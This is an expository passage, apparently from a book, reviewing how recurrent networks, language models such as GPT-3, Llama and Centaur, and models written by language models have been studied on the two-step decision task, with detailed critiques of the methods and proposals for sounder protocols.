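The networks described so far each had a single set of weights and showed a single strategy. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an agent from two LSTMs to ask why brains might have both a habitual and a deliberate system. They argue that an agent copes better with new tasks if it captures as much of its own behaviour as possible in a simple form.

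The two networks are the same size and receive the same inputs. The *control network* chooses the actions. The *default network* learns to imitate the control network, but random noise in its weights limits how much information they can hold. The control network, in turn, pays a penalty for departing from the default. If π(a) is the probability that the control network gives to action a, and π₀(a) is the default network's probability, the size of the departure is:

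D = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the networks agree. If the control network gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the default gives 0.5 to each, D is about 0.37. If the default gives 0.8 and 0.2, D is only about 0.04. The whole agent learns to maximise:

expected reward − α · D − β · (complexity of the default network)

The weights α and β set how heavily disagreement and complexity are penalised. The default network therefore tends to learn common behaviour that it can represent simply, and the control network departs from it when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

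Moskovitz and colleagues changed the two-step task so that a latent-state rule with two entries would no longer be enough. Common transitions had a probability of 80%, and the second-stage states gave rewards with probabilities of 90% and 10%. On each trial there was a 2.5% chance that the rewards would swap and a 5% chance that the transitions would reverse. An extra input signalled which transitions were in force, although the agent had to learn what the signal meant. The best first choice now depended on a combination:

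| Better state | Signal | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | A leads mostly to pink | A |
| Pink | A leads mostly to blue | B |
| Blue | A leads mostly to pink | B |
| Blue | A leads mostly to blue | A |

One policy uses the better state and the signal together, since neither is useful alone. A simpler policy ignores both and repeats whatever choice was rewarded. This works fairly well for a while because the best choice stays the same for about 14 trials on average. The two policies therefore differ in complexity, as the theory requires.

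After 16,000 episodes of 100 trials each, under some settings of α and β, the control network showed the model-based pattern and the default network showed the model-free one, as expected. Because the control network chose the actions, the agent as a whole looked model-based. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network and let the default network act, behaviour shifted away from the model-based pattern. They compare this with experiments in which disrupting the prefrontal cortex made people's choices less model-based.

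Removing the other network adds little to the evidence for the split, because the default network's preferences were already model-free and the removal only put them into effect. The split itself is more interesting, because both networks had the same design and inputs. But Moskovitz and colleagues tried 54 combinations of α, β and reward size, with eight random starting points for each, and saw mixed patterns across most of them. They chose the settings for their main results after this search. The clean split came from a β of 100, while their own measure of the agent's total description length on this task was lowest at a β of 1. The theory shows that a single objective can produce such a split, but doesn't predict that it will.

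The model-based pattern in the control network also may not come from model-based computation. Moskovitz and colleagues made the transitions reversible because of the shortcut that Akam, Costa and Dayan had described, and they cite the 2018 simulations as showing that "genuinely model-based computations" can arise in recurrent networks. Li and Mattar's results cast doubt on that claim for the ordinary version of the task. The version with a signal still has only four combinations to learn, and the agent practised them for 1.6 million trials, so it could have learned the four rows of the table as fixed rules.

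The mixed results matter for interpreting human scores. In one of the mixed settings, each network on its own showed significant signs of both strategies, so the agent contained neither a pure planner nor a pure model-free learner. Only the control network made choices. The hybrid model would probably give such an agent a w between 0 and 1, as it does for most people, and researchers would naturally interpret that score as a blend of the two pure strategies.

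## Language models as participants

A recurrent network receives the two-step task as numbers and needs thousands of training episodes to play it well. A language model can play straight away if a researcher turns the task into a story. Binz and Schulz did this for GPT-3 in 2022, and Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the same story to 35 models in 2024. Both groups reported signs of model-based choice. But the story reveals part of the task's structure, so a model can produce those signs without planning.

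### The task as a story

The player travels to planets in search of treasure. In the first stage, the player chooses between two spaceships, one to planet X and one to planet Y. Each ship reaches its intended planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time. Each planet has two aliens, and the player picks one to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. An alien's chance of giving treasure starts between 25% and 75% and drifts slowly.

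A program runs the game and writes the prompt. The prompt opens with the goal and a note that the aliens' chances change, but it leaves out that a ship can miss its planet. A log of earlier trips follows, one line per trip. The prompt ends with the question, "Do you want to take the spaceship to planet X or planet Y?", and the start of an answer, cut off just before the letter.

The language model supplies the letter. The program then draws the planet at random, adds the arrival to the text and prompts the model in the same way to choose an alien. After the second answer, the program draws the result, adds the trip to the log and prompts the model to choose the next ship.

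Coda-Forno and colleagues print an example from the fifth day of a game. Its log contains these trips:

| Trip | Ship boarded | Planet reached | Alien | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days ago | Y | Y | J | Treasure |
| 3 days ago | Y | X | D | Treasure |
| 2 days ago | Y | Y | J | Junk |
| 1 day ago | Y | X | D | Treasure |

With the settings of the earlier worked example, the two learners would favor different ships next. The model-free learner now values ship Y at about 0.72 and the untried ship X at 0.5, so it boards Y again with a probability of 0.75. The model-based learner values alien D on planet X at 0.875, while the best alien on planet Y is the untried one, at 0.5, so it picks ship X with a probability of 0.68.

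The printed answer is Y, but it is only there to show the format and isn't evidence about any model.

### GPT-3 in 2022

Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 trips each with the largest GPT-3 model. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of word is. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable word. All the variation between games therefore came from the program's random draws.

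After finding treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to board the same ship again if the transition had been rare (t = −6.16), but after receiving junk, it was more likely to (t = 2.33). In their 2023 *PNAS* paper, Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a "deliberate model-based approach".

The statistics also show that GPT-3 leaned toward the choices a planner would make, but not strongly. The degrees of freedom (1,982 and 1,814) correspond to 1,984 choices after treasure and 1,816 after junk. That is 3,800 choices in total, or 19 in each of the 200 games, so each test compared all the rare transitions with all the common ones. If 30% of the transitions in each group were rare, a t of −6.16 means a gap between rare and common transitions of at most about 15 percentage points, and a t of 2.33 means a gap of at most about 6.

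The tests also treat the 3,800 choices as independent, although choices from the same game share aliens and much of the log. This probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The result after treasure would probably hold in an analysis that accounted for this, but the result after junk might not.

A weak effect after junk isn't evidence against planning. In the earlier worked example, a planner that started with equal values showed a clear difference between common and rare transitions after a win but none after a loss. Most of a 20-trip game is made up of early trials like these.

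Two of GPT-3's other results are harder to reconcile with deliberate planning. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer every time. In a test of causal reasoning, the prompt described how substances in wine casks affected each other, and GPT-3's predictions stayed the same when Binz and Schulz changed the description. Planning in the two-step task also requires using the task's structure, so GPT-3 may have found an easier way to play.

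Binz and Schulz acknowledge that GPT-3 might behave differently if they changed the program that writes the prompts. They add that success on such classic tasks might show only that the tasks are too simple.

### Thirty-five models in 2024

Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the 20-trip game and the temperature of zero and ran 100 games per model by default. Their score, model-basedness, is the coefficient for the reward-by-transition interaction, scaled so that random choice scores 0 and the average person scores 1. *CogBattery* (2026), a later benchmark, lists 40 models for the published version of the study.

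OpenAI's GPT-4 scored well above 1. Coda-Forno and colleagues report that the commercial models that could solve the task were at least as model-based as people. Across all 35 models, those with more parameters (adjustable weights) tended to score higher (coefficient 0.481 ± 0.22). The amount of training data and the use of code in training had no clear effect.

The effect of size is difficult to isolate in this sample. All six commercial models had at least 100 billion parameters by the researchers' estimates, while none of the 29 open models had more than 70 billion. Companies also train and adjust commercial models differently from open ones. Of the open models, 24 belonged to the LLaMA-2 family or derived from it. The regression accounted for such family ties, but the sample still lacked large open models and small commercial ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that the lack of public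 information about commercial models may make the analysis less precise.

A score above 1 also doesn't mean that a model plans better than a person. The interaction grows when a player chooses more consistently, even if its planning stays the same. On the index from the section on reading a strategy, the average person in the online experiment scored 0.13. A pure planner with β at 5 and a clear favourite on each planet scored 0.48. If that planner always took the option with the higher value, as a model does at a temperature of zero, it would score 2. People choose less consistently and have a strong habit of repeating their choices, so a model could exceed their average just by being more consistent or repeating less.

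### Asking for reasoning first

In the standard version, a model has to answer with a single letter and can't write anything down first. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried two prompts that let five of the models (GPT-4, Claude-1, Claude-2, Google's PaLM-2 and LLaMA-2) reason in writing.

Chain-of-thought prompting asked the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each one. Step-back prompting asked it to identify the key concepts and principles before using them to reason. In an average across the five models, weighted toward the more precise estimates, chain-of-thought prompting raised model-basedness by about 65% and step-back prompting by about 119%.

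Written reasoning could help a model plan. Before choosing a letter, the model could go through the log, note which planet has the better alien and work out which ship usually goes there. Similarly, many of the volunteers in Lisbon began to plan only after the researchers explained the task. But a model given the step-back prompt may also think about what kind of problem this is. If it recognises the task as a famous experiment, it might follow what it has read about good play.

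Coda-Forno and colleagues call these findings an initial observation. They left out the other models partly because smaller ones tend to produce erratic text when free to reason. The percentages are relative to each model's normal score, so an increase of 119% would raise a score of 1 to about 2.2, which an ordinary planner could reach by choosing more consistently.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

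Companies have since replaced most of these models, and many newer ones reason at length by default before they answer. Two studies from 2026 include the two-step task.

Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025 with a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. They wanted to know whether prompting alone could match the benefit of the thinking mode. In their method, the model repeatedly chooses two specialised prompts, answers each one separately and combines the answers before deciding. They compared this with direct answers and with two simpler methods that used the same number of calls to the model. In one, they took a majority vote among many answers, and in the other, they repeatedly asked the model to reconsider.

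The table gives their two-step results for the smallest and largest models, with the thinking mode off. Both measures use CogBench's scale.

| Method | Model-basedness, 8 billion parameters | Reward, 8 billion | Model-basedness, 32 billion | Reward, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.84 | 0.00 | 3.05 | 0.00 |
| Majority vote | −0.08 | 0.98 | 2.23 | 0.96 |
| Repeated reconsideration | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.80 | −2.16 |
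| NeuReasoner | 4.41 | 0.44 | 3.56 | 2.67 |

The larger model had the higher score when it answered directly, as expected from the 2024 results. NeuReasoner had the highest score at both sizes. Javadov and colleagues report that, across all seven experiments, NeuReasoner and the thinking mode changed the measures of deliberation in similar ways but affected exploration differently.

The two-step figures are too uncertain to support many conclusions, because each comes from a single session of about 25 trips. Such a session has about seven rare transitions, three or four of them rewarded. For a player with the average person's stay probabilities, the standard error of the interaction index would be about 0.4, three times the average person's score of 0.13. If the benchmark's human average is similar, a score of 3 is only about one standard error above 0.

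Majority voting scored low at the smaller size. Javadov and colleagues suggest that voting destroys the link between consecutive trials that planning needs. But every vote is based on the same log. If most individual answers followed a plan, the vote should follow it more reliably, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, ran many more games but measured only the reward. The benchmark is mainly for small decision models that return a choice directly, without writing text. Across 100 runs of the two-step task, random choice earned 0.50 per trip, and the seven open models earned between 0.49 and 0.53. Only two of them, Intern-Decision and Nox, did reliably better than chance. A commercial decision model called Jev earned 0.55, and a Claude 5.5 model earned the same even though it could reason before each answer.

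Neither study reports an interaction score for a leading model of 2026. Hou's results show that some current models collect more treasure than expected by chance, but reward in the original task is a poor measure of planning.

### High reward and model-basedness

Based on the commercial models' results, Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that performance on the task can indicate how model-based a language model is, and that model-basedness seems to emerge in high-performing models. However, they note in their appendix that model-based and model-free players earn the same average reward by design.

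Both statements can be true if something else, such as how well a model reads the log, raises both measures. A model that reads the log well can find the better alien on each planet, which earns treasure, and respond to rare transitions, which raises the interaction, while a model that reads it poorly will do neither.

Most of what a player can gain over random choice comes from choosing the better alien. If the chances of treasure are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, a player who knew them exactly would find treasure on about 61% of trips, compared with 50% for random choice. Of those 11 extra points, about 8 come from picking the better alien on whichever planet the ship reaches and fewer than 3 from picking the right ship. Model-based and model-free learners choose between aliens in the same way. If Hou's version uses the original chances, Jev and Claude could have earned their 0.55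 while choosing ships at random.

The Qwen3 results fit this explanation loosely. The larger model scored 3.05 for model-basedness when it answered directly, but its reward was no better than chance. With majority voting, the smaller model earned about as much as a person but showed no sign of planning. Each result again comes from a single session, and over 25 trips the standard error of the average reward is about 10 percentage points, which is almost as large as the gap between random and perfect play.

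### What the names give away

The larger problem with the story is the ships' names. The ship "to planet X" usually goes to planet X, so a model can learn where each ship usually goes from the words alone. People in the 2011 experiment had to learn this from experience.

A player could therefore use a rule about names. If the last trip brought treasure, answer with the name of the planet where it happened. If it brought junk, answer with the name of the other planet. Suppose that the player has just boarded ship Y:

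| What happened | Answer under the rule | How the analysis counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached Y, treasure | Y | Stay after a rewarded common transition |
| Reached X, treasure | X | Switch after a rewarded rare transition |
| Reached Y, junk | X | Switch after an unrewarded common transition |
| Reached X, junk | Y | Stay after an unrewarded rare transition |

This is the strongest possible reward-by-transition interaction. The cue-following learner in the section on misleading signatures produced the same pattern, but it needed long practice to discover its rule, while here the names provide the rule from the first trip.

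The format may even encourage a language model to match names. In each line of the log, the ship comes first, then the planet reached, then the alien and the result, so the planet's name is closer to the word "treasures" than the ship's name is. The model must then name a planet. A system trained to continue text might favour the name that most recently appeared near a good result.

GPT-3 can't always have followed this rule, because the gap between common and rare transitions would then have been 100 percentage points, and it was 15 or less. But GPT-3 could have produced the gaps that Binz and Schulz found if it matched names on some trips and also tended to repeat its last answer.

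The original interpretation can be defended on the grounds that a planner may use a model of the task that it was given in words. Someone who boards the ship to planet X because she wants to reach planet X is using knowledge of where the ship goes. The ships' names make planning and name-matching lead to much the same choices, so the interaction can't separate the two, and the names aren't evidence that GPT-3 or GPT-4 failed to plan.

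### A single answer in place of a probability

The temperature of zero can distort the score in either direction. A model that gives ship X a probability of 51% will board X every time, just like a model that gives it 99%. If a slight preference switches between ships depending on the previous reward and transition, the stay probabilities will show a much stronger pattern than the model's own probabilities do. A strong preference for one ship can hide the pattern altogether.

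Hou's results include a clear example from another task, in which the better of two options changes from time to time. Minitaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, picked the same option on all 800 trials because the probability it gave that option ranged from 0.56 to 0.93 and never fell below one half. In the two-step task, a player like this would stay after every trip and have an interaction of exactly zero, even if its probabilities rose and fell as a planner's would.

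The same thing happened to repeated errors in a card-sorting task, in which players have to discover a rule that changes without warning. With the same weights, about 17% of Minitaur's choices repeated the previous wrong rule when Hou sampled them from its probabilities, compared with 48% when Minitaur always took its most probable option. The two-step analysis also counts repeated choices, so the method of extracting choices probably matters there too.

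Another cause of repeated choices is specific to language models. In a different game, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 preferred the option it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. They suggest that this is partly due to its training, because a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. In the two-step task, every trip on ship Y adds another line to the log that mentions the spaceship to planet Y.

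### Short games and familiar material

A hundred games of 20 trips each provide enough data, because the researcher can pool their 1,900 choices to stay or switch. But such short games only show how a model plays at the start. If the aliens' chances drift at the original rate, they typically move by only about 11 percentage points in 20 trips, so the model hardly needs to notice the change. The results also don't show whether the model would keep using old trips sensibly as the log grew.

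In 2024, a practical reason for short games was that several of the models could not process a long log at once. Each line of the log contains about 21 words, so 200 trips would take more than 4,000 words. Length can still cause trouble. In Hou's study, the software that ran one of the decision models kept only the beginning of long prompts, and on some calls in other tasks it cut off the question.

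The models of 2026 may also have been trained on more material about the task than GPT-3 was. Binz and Schulz's prompts have been public since 2022, and Coda-Forno and colleagues published theirs with their code. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists three two-step experiments in Psych-101, a public collection of human choices written out as text. A model trained on such material may have learned what a participant's choices usually look like.

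Hou found a possible case of such exposure in another task, where some of the probabilities that a Claude model gave for people's judgements of politeness closely matched the published human results. For the two-step task, exposure to human play might not improve the reward. Minitaur, which was trained on data from Psych-101, earned 0.51 per trip, not reliably more than chance. People also earn little more than chance in the original task, so a model that imitated them well would do the same.

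### A sounder protocol

The most important change would be to name the ships with two unrelated words. A researcher could then state in the prompt that each ship goes mainly to one planet, without saying which. This matches what people were told in 2011. Twenty trips should be enough for a model to learn which planet each ship usually goes to, because a simple count of arrivals soon becomes reliable.

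Swapping the names is a harder test. The ship called X would now go mostly to planet Y, and the prompt would warn that names may be misleading. Name-matching and planning then predict opposite results:

| Names of the ships | Interaction from name-matching | Interaction from planning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the usual planet | Positive | Positive |
| Unrelated to the planets | About zero | Positive once the player knows the transitions |
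| Swapped | Negative | Positive once the player knows the transitions |

The transitions should also vary. If the program decides at random in each game which ship goes where, a model can't rely on an answer it learned in training. Reversing the transitions partway through a game makes the task harder still, because the older lines of the log then point to the wrong ship. People find such reversals hard, so a model that fails after one might still be able to plan in the ordinary task.

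A researcher testing a language model can write any log she likes and then change one word, so she doesn't have to wait for an informative trip to occur by chance. Suppose a log begins with four trips on ship Y that all reach planet Y and bring treasure from alien J. On the fifth trip, ship Y makes a rare transition to planet X, where alien D also gives treasure. With the earlier settings and the original names, a planner values J at 0.97 and D at 0.75, and boards ship Y again with probability 0.61. A player that only matches the name in the last line would switch to ship X. Changing "treasures" to "junk" in one of the earlier lines shows whether older trips affect the choice.

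For this kind of comparison, the researcher should record the probability the model assigns to each ship, if the system provides it. Otherwise, she can ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and count how often the model chooses each ship. Either method shows a shift from 55% to 75% in the probability of choosing a ship, which a single answer at a temperature of zero would hide.

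The researcher also needs simulated reference learners that play the same games. Binz and Schulz showed how a planner and a model-free learner behave, but they adapted those plots from the 2011 paper. A fair comparison would include a simulated cue-follower, latent-state learner and name-matcher, all playing games of the same length and scored with the same code. Their results would show how often a player that can't plan reaches a high score by luck. The researcher could then check which learner best predicts the language model's choices trip by trip, as Li and Mattar did for recurrent networks.

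Finally, a researcher should vary the order of the ships and the letters for the aliens. GPT-3's answer to the card puzzle depended on the order of the cards, and Hou suspects that some decision models stopped searching for information partly because "stop" was always the first option. The researcher should also replace the space story with others that share its structure. If the interaction appears only with spaceships, it may depend on familiarity with the published task.

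A hundred games of 201 trips need 40,200 answers. Hou recorded costs of $0.34 to $8.96 per 1,000 decisions for the Claude models. At those rates, the whole set would cost about $14 to $360, although the longer logs would raise the price.

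## Inside language models, and networks fitted to human choices

A language model's choices on the two-step task can be explained in several ways, so some researchers have looked at the model's internal activity while it does the task. Others have trained networks to predict people's choices. If such a network predicts those choices much better than the hybrid model does, the hybrid model's two strategies and single weight may not fully describe how people choose.

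### Llama and the prediction error

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on a simplified relative of the two-step task. In each round, Llama picks left, which always leads to an apple, or right, which always leads to an orange. It then picks left or right again and receives a fixed number of points for that pair of choices. The prompt lists every earlier round. A program made random choices in the first seven of the 30 rounds to give Llama some experience to learn from.

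Over 100 games, Llama did better than chance and often found the best route. A smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, performed at about chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted three simulated learners to the larger model's choices:

| Learner | What guides its choices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Stored values that include later rewards | 2,729 |
| Myopic | Stored values that include only the immediate reward | 2,864 |
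| Repetition | How often it has made each choice before | 5,745 |

Q-learning is a model-free algorithm much like SARSA, but its first prediction error uses the value of the best option in the new state, even if the learner then picks another. It fit Llama's choices best, though not closely. If the scores cover only the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, random guessing would score about 3,188, and Q-learning gave a typical choice a probability of about 55%.

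The first choice in a round never earns points directly, so the myopic learner has no reason to prefer left or right. The myopic learner's worse score is evidence that Llama's first choices took account of what came later. A planner's choices would too, but Demircan and colleagues did not fit one to this task. The task also has no rare transitions, so the reward-by-transition interaction cannot be calculated.

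To look inside Llama, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. Llama processes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each one through 80 blocks of computation. After each block, a list of 8,192 numbers represents the token. A single number in this list may contribute to many unrelated concepts, which makes the list hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the list into a set of features and then rebuilds the list from them. Training minimises:

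(difference between the original and rebuilt lists)² + β · (penalty for feature activity)

The penalty keeps most features at zero, so each one that remains active is more likely to have a single meaning. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block, with up to 16,384 features, and ended up with a few dozen active ones.

They then looked for features that rose and fell with the Q-learner's prediction errors. Suppose all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the learner goes left, sees the apple, picks right and gets 9 points. The error is 0 at the apple and 9 when the points arrive, so the value of picking right at the apple rises to 0.9. The next time the learner reaches the apple, it has an error of about 0.9 before any points arrive. A myopic learner would never have an error at the apple.

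The best match was a feature in block 34, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's errors, so the errors account for about a third of the feature's variation. The feature also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or transitions partway through a game.

A correlation doesn't show that Llama uses the feature, so the researchers altered the feature. Before each choice, they replaced the activity in block 34 with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, in which this feature was set to zero. Llama then performed worse, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature to −10 also weakened the match between later features and the Q-learner's values and errors. As a control, they switched off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block, and this did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. However, a feature with almost no correlation may also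 be rarely active. A stricter control would be a feature that was as active as the original one but unrelated to the errors.

In another experiment, Demircan and colleagues did compare a model-free kind of learning with a model of transitions. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk around a network of 15 points, with no rewards. Its features correlated more strongly with a successor representation, the stored long-run predictions described earlier, than with a table of one-step transition probabilities (0.62 versus 0.49). Switching off one feature linked to the errors reduced Llama's accuracy at predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible was 25%.

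This means Llama could look like a planner without planning, because a successor representation can produce the same first-stage choices as a planner in the two-step task. It doesn't show that GPT-3 or the models in *CogBench* did so. Those models played a different task from Llama's and were called "model-based" because of the reward-by-transition interaction, while Llama's choices best matched the only learner in the comparison that valued later rewards. The two results are compatible, but neither is a test of the other.

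The prediction-error feature suggests that Llama compares each outcome with an expected one, but the expectation could come from a stored value or from looking up earlier rounds in the prompt, so the feature doesn't settle the question either. The recurrent networks in the DeepMind simulations had prediction errors that resembled a planner's, although a network can produce such errors without looking ahead.

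Games in which the transitions change would be more informative. Suppose the apple is worth 9 points and the orange 6, and left starts leading to the orange. A planner that notices the swap goes right on the next round. A simple Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would still value left at about 7.8 after five rounds, compared with 6 for right. Demircan and colleagues already had Llama play such games to train the autoencoders, so fitting a planner to those choices would be a natural next step.

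### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 160 experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each text describes one person's whole session, including the instructions, choices and results.

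They started from Llama 3.1 70B and kept its weights fixed. To each layer they added an adapter, a pair of small matrices that adjust the layer's output:

Y = X · W + α · X · L₁ · L₂

X is the layer's input, W contains the original weights, L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, and α sets how strongly the adapter affects the layer's output. The adapters add only 0.15% to the number of weights. Centaur is the result of training them to make people's actual choices more probable. The training did not score the model's predictions of the rest of the text.

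The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, which was not in Psych-101. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), gives the full results for held-out participants. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods per choice, and guessing between two options would score 0.69:

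| | Two-step experiments in Psych-101, new people | Magic-carpet version |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Hybrid model | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On the experiments in Psych-101, Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 61%, compared with 55% for the hybrid model. Llama, before any training on these data, did almost as well as the hybrid model.

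The comparison puts the hybrid model at a disadvantage, though. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters, with a single w, to everyone in the training data and used it to predict new people. Centaur uses all of a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, so it can adjust to someone who plans a lot or rarely switches. When Daw and colleagues fitted the hybrid model to each person separately, its median score was about 0.51 per choice, close to Centaur's. They scored the model on the choices they had fitted it to, and their participants were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of Centaur's advantage could come from adapting to individuals.

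The magic-carpet test has a similar problem. The hybrid model kept the parameters it had learned from a spaceship experiment, but Feher da Silva and Hare had found that people behaved much more like pure planners with the magic-carpet instructions. The model's weight on planning, w, may therefore have been too low for the magic-carpet group. Centaur's results are strong evidence that one weight doesn't describe everyone, but weak evidence that one weight per person isn't enough.

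Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task by itself, with its own choices added to the prompt. They estimated how model-based each simulated session was, and the estimates had two peaks, as people's did. Some sessions were purely model-free, some purely model-based and others mixed. This also supports giving each person a separate weight. The estimates can't reveal a third strategy, however, because they place every session on a line between model-free and model-based.

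Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans from 94 people doing the task. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex. Binz and colleagues point out that this may reflect how well Centaur predicts the choices themselves, since participants pressed the buttons with their right hands.

### Prediction and explanation

Critics doubt that Centaur explains human choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says the case for Centaur infers a similar underlying process from similar behaviour, and raises theoretical concerns about that inference. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) more generally criticises treating prediction as explanation in cognitive science.

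In the two-step task, for example, a researcher can't tell from the probability Centaur assigns to a choice whether the person planned. That probability could depend on how the person responds to rare transitions, on a habit of repeating choices, or on some pattern that nobody has named. The hybrid model predicts less well, but it gives a definite account of each choice that an experiment can disprove.

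Predicting a choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Someone who repeats her first-stage choice 70% of the time is fairly easy to predict with the rule "same as last time", but a simulated participant that always followed this rule would never switch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests Centaur on both predicting and generating choices, and compares it with models built for individual experimental tasks. Binz and colleagues agree that generating choices is the stronger test, and the two-step sessions simulated with Centaur were a test of this kind.

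Binz and colleagues mainly answer the objection by using Centaur to improve simpler models. In scientific regret minimisation, a researcher looks for choices that Centaur predicts well and a simple model predicts badly, works out what those choices have in common, and revises the simple model. They tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. The revision lowered the simple model's score on the Akaike information criterion (where lower is better) from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The revised model combined two rules using a single weight, which was enough for that task.

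*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses language-model agents to develop theories from Centaur's simulated participants, then tests the theories on ten human experiments. These experiments involve choices between pairs of options, so they don't bear directly on the two-step task.

### A weight that changes

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply regret minimisation to the two-step task, using a language model's internal features as a guide. They use sparse autoencoders, as Demircan and colleagues did, but group features that respond to similar material into larger units called parcels. They settle on 270 parcels for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They label each parcel with a function, then check the label by altering the parcel's activity and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected.

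They then have a language model simulate people's choices and look for parcels whose activity accompanies different strategies. For the two-step task, this led them to a hybrid model in which w changes instead of staying fixed. They report that their refined models fit held-out behaviour better than the classical ones. This test matters more than where the idea came from, because a pattern inside a language model is evidence about people only once it improves predictions of what they do.

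A model with a changing w still assumes two strategies but lets their weighting vary. This seems reasonable, since people may start or stop planning partway through a session, but a better fit doesn't prove that the balance between strategies changed. For example, the pure planner from the section on misleading signatures had a learning rate of 0.5 after common transitions and 0.1 after rare ones. A hybrid learner with a constant learning rate of 0.5 would match the planner's next choice exactly if w were 1 after every common transition and about 0.77 after every rare one. w would then appear to change from trial to trial, even though the planner always planned.

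### Very small networks

A researcher can also fit a network small enough to understand, as Ji-An, Benna and Mattar did in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). A network with fewer units can remember less between trials, which limits the strategies it can follow. If the network has only one unit, a researcher can draw a graph for each kind of trial, showing how that kind of trial changes the unit's activity.

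The number of units a network needs to predict a person's choices can also indicate how much the person is keeping track of. In the version of the task with one option in each second-stage state, a latent-state learner has to remember only its belief about which state is better, while the hybrid learner has to remember four values and its last choice. If a one-unit network predicted a person's new choices as well as larger networks did, the hybrid model would be more complicated than necessary to predict those choices. If the one-unit network did worse, the person would probably be keeping track of more than a single belief.

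### Cognitive models written by a language model

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, argue that small networks and similar methods still depend on a structure that the researcher chooses in advance. Their system, DisCo, uses an open language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to write candidate models as short computer programs. It fits each program to people's choices, then shows the language model some of the best and asks for improved versions. Each search produced 200 candidates.

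For the two-step task, they used 548 people from Gillan and colleagues' 2016 study, with 200 trials each. The system fitted a program's parameters to a person's first 100 trials and scored its predictions on the last 100. The final scores come from people whom the search had not used. The measure was the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better:

BIC = k · ln(n) + 2 · negative log-likelihood

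Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations.

| Model | Average BIC per person |
|---|---|
| Model-free baseline | 257.9 |
| Hybrid baseline | 255.2 |
| Found from a model that guesses | 240.5 |
| Found from the model-free baseline | 221.2 |
| Found from the hybrid baseline | 221.3 |

Both baselines leave out λ and the tendency to repeat choices, so they are weaker than Daw and colleagues' models. Some of the improvement probably comes from making up for these omissions. The best model found from the model-free baseline adds only one parameter, which makes all stored values shrink a little after each trial. If they shrink by a fifth, an option that the person hasn't chosen for ten trials keeps about 11% of its value. New rewards raise the values of the options the person has been choosing, so the model tends to repeat those choices.

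This model has no information about transitions, yet it predicted choices as well as the models developed from the hybrid. The participants may still have been planning, because half of the choices are at the second stage, where planning makes no difference, and the reward-by-transition interaction comes from small differences in the other half. A model can therefore fail to reproduce the interaction and still predict choices well overall. Simulating this model and calculating its stay probabilities would show whether it reproduces the interaction.

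The best model found from the hybrid baseline keeps w and the shrinking values, and adds a bias against repeating the first-stage choice after an unrewarded trial, whichever transition occurred. The bias changes what w means. If a pure planner with β at 5 and a clear favourite in each state subtracted 0.1 from the value of its previous choice after every loss, its chance of staying would average 0.50 after a reward and about 0.38 after a loss. Researchers using the usual analysis would interpret this difference as model-free learning, but the planner has no stored first-stage values, only a tendency to switch after losing.

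Kwon and colleagues also ran GeCCo, an earlier system that uses a language model to write cognitive models. The model it found dropped w. When they fitted and scored the models on each person's whole session, GeCCo's valid models averaged 384.6, DisCo's 384.9, and the hybrid baseline 478.1. Again, models with quite different structures described the choices about equally well.

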